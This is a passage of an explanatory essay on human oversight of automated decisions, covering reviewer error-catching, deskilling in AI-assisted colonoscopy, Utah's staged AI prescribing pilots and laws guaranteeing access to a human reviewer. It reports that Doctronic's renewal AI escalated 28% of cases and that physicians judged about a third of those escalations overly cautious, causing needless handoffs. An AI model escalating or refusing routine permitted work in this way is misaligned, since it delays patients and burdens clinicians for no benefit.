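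The share of decisions that reviewers change is more informative, but ambiguous. Suppose they overturn 3% of the refusals a bot proposes. If the bot is wrong 3% of the time, they may be catching every error. If it is wrong 20% of the time, they are missing at least 85% of its errors. The auditor can tell these cases apart by planting proposals known to be wrong, as Anthropic's contractor did when it put dangerous commands into approval prompts. Some planted proposals should be correct, because a reviewer who overturned everything would also catch every error.

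Reviewers may see a mistake and still let it stand. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that an expert who overrules an AI may later have to defend that choice, so agreeing can feel less risky. An auditor can check whether the procedures add to this pressure, for example by letting staff agree with one click but requiring a written justification or a manager's approval to overturn the system.

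Reviewers can also lose skill, and the auditor can test for this by giving them seeded cases without the AI's help. The operator should run the same test before it introduces the AI, or it will have nothing to compare the later scores with.

### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after.

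The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, no improvement on the original 28.4%.

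Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. Other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI whose comments also appear in Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that extra work may have tired the doctors. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

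Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many growths they find. It is also unclear whether later patients were assigned at random to examinations without AI. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as would happen if they had simply had an unusually good three months.

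The harm to patients is uncertain too. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. The growths the doctors stopped finding may mostly have been less dangerous ones, but the study was too small to be sure.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

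| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. The trial doesn't rule out a loss, though, because its interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

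*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a separate study, is also reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that the study lasted three years, so the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

The Norwegian doctors stopped using the AI completely before their final examinations, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may therefore fade once the AI is gone. This is less reassuring for an escalation path, where staff are more like the Polish doctors. They work alongside the AI every day and have to manage without it when a hard case arrives.

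### Utah's planned withdrawal of doctors

Utah is letting a company reduce human review in stages announced beforehand. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Physicians then review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and in the last stage they check only a weekly sample.

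Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the middle stage ends at the 500th prescription, but KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes it as covering about 500 more patients after the first 100.

The pilot removes routine review but keeps the escalation path. Severe cases go to a doctor, as do patients who need anything other than a cream or similar skin treatment. According to KSL, patients have weekly check-ins, those who don't improve are referred to a clinician, and clinicians are available by video or phone at all hours.

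In the first stage, physicians can prevent harm, because they see each prescription before the patient does. But 100 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If the AI makes a serious error once in 1,000 patients, the chance that one will turn up is only about 10% in the first 100 patients and 39% in the first 500. If physicians find no serious error in all 500, the true rate could still be about 0.6%.

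In the middle stage, a physician who finds an error can only contact the patient and change the treatment. Once the weekly sampling begins, physicians will never see most of the bad prescriptions. A large enough sample can still show whether errors are becoming more common. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week, they would have about a 65% chance over a year of seeing at least one of the errors that occur once in 1,000 prescriptions.

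These figures apply only if the physician recognises an error on sight. Some problems will not be visible in patients' photographs, and a bad reaction to a cream may appear weeks after a physician approved it. The weekly check-ins are better suited to finding these problems, provided patients keep responding.

Nolla tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to its chief medical adviser. The company sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state's new pilots will have outside evaluators. A staged plan also needs a rule for going back a stage, for instance when the company changes its model, because the first 500 reviews are evidence only about the version that physicians reviewed.

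In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a longer period of close review, with physicians checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Human Progress's summary of the first results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

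In 1,000 cases, that would mean about 87 needless handoffs and about 22 renewals that neither physician supported. The 97% figure is lenient because it counts a renewal as correct even if one of the two physicians objected. If each physician objected to 17% of renewals, independently of the other, at least one would still approve 97% of them. Physicians' objections probably overlap, so the real objection rate is likely to be lower than 17%, but the operator should publish how often the two disagreed.

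Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Patients whose cases are not sampled do lose the protection of that review. The objection is weaker when the purpose of sampling is to learn about the system, because a physician who reads 20 cases closely may notice more than one who clicks through 500.

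### What the law requires

Most laws on human review apply only to decisions with serious consequences. Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions the person explicitly consents to and decisions necessary for a contract. In both cases, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

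Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

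Several American states have their own laws, which Elliott surveys. Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect in January 2027 and lets consumers request human review when an automated system makes a consequential decision against them. The reviewer must be trained and able to overturn the decision. California already bars health insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm and requires a licensed human to make the decision. This protects patients who would never have thought to appeal. A right to request review helps only those who use it, and few of the people accused in Michigan appealed.

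None of these laws would clearly have helped Pollick, who had lost $125 to hackers and wanted to talk to someone about it. California's AB 1609 covers this kind of everyday problem. The governor signed it in September 2026, and it became law on the 28th, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). It should apply from January 2027, when new California statutes normally take effect.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz summarizes the main duties. A business with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue must let customers ask for a human agent through its website during regular business hours. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day. It must also tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot and post its customer service number where people can see it. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) adds that public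 prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $10,000.

Assemblymember Rick Zbur, who wrote the bill, originally wanted a five-minute limit. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called that version too rigid, and Government Technology reports that lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour. Under the final version, a customer who discovers a theft at 11 p.m. has no right to reach anyone until the next working day, and a company that makes a good-faith effort may comply even when the wait exceeds 15 minutes.

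California also has a narrower law for food delivery. CX Dive reports that when automation cannot resolve a customer's problem, the delivery platform must promptly connect them with a person.

### A right to a person with no power

A company could obey a rule that customers must be able to reach a person and still give them nobody who can help. It could hire agents who answer within 15 minutes but only apologise and read from the same help pages as the bot. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's summary of AB 1609 lists duties about how quickly a customer reaches an agent, but none about what the agent can decide. A time limit may make this worse, because the cheapest way to meet it is to have many people with little training answer first. Customers would then need an extra step to reach the few who can reverse a decision.

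Colorado's law deals with this directly by requiring a reviewer who can overturn the decision. California's new privacy rules do so indirectly, by requiring businesses from 2027 to let consumers opt out of automated systems for significant decisions unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Elliott complains that this exception turns human review into a loophole for companies. The exception does take away the consumer's choice to avoid the automated system, but it also gives companies a reason to pay for reviewers with real authority.

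Formal authority is not enough, either. The manager in the ICO's case study had it but did not use it, and the staff in Robodebt's manual trial had to follow the computer's rule. A law can require that reviewers have the power to overturn a decision, but it is much harder to ensure that they have enough time and information to use it.

This is a good argument for stronger rights but a poor one for having none. Even a human agent who cannot approve a refund can tell a customer which documents are missing or notice a pattern in the complaints. Companies could also require these agents to say what they cannot decide and who can, so that customers don't mistake the conversation for a review of their case.

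Regulators could check for powerless reviewers without reading a company's procedures. They could plant cases in which the bot's decision is plainly wrong, ask for a person each time, and count how often the first person who answers corrects the decision.
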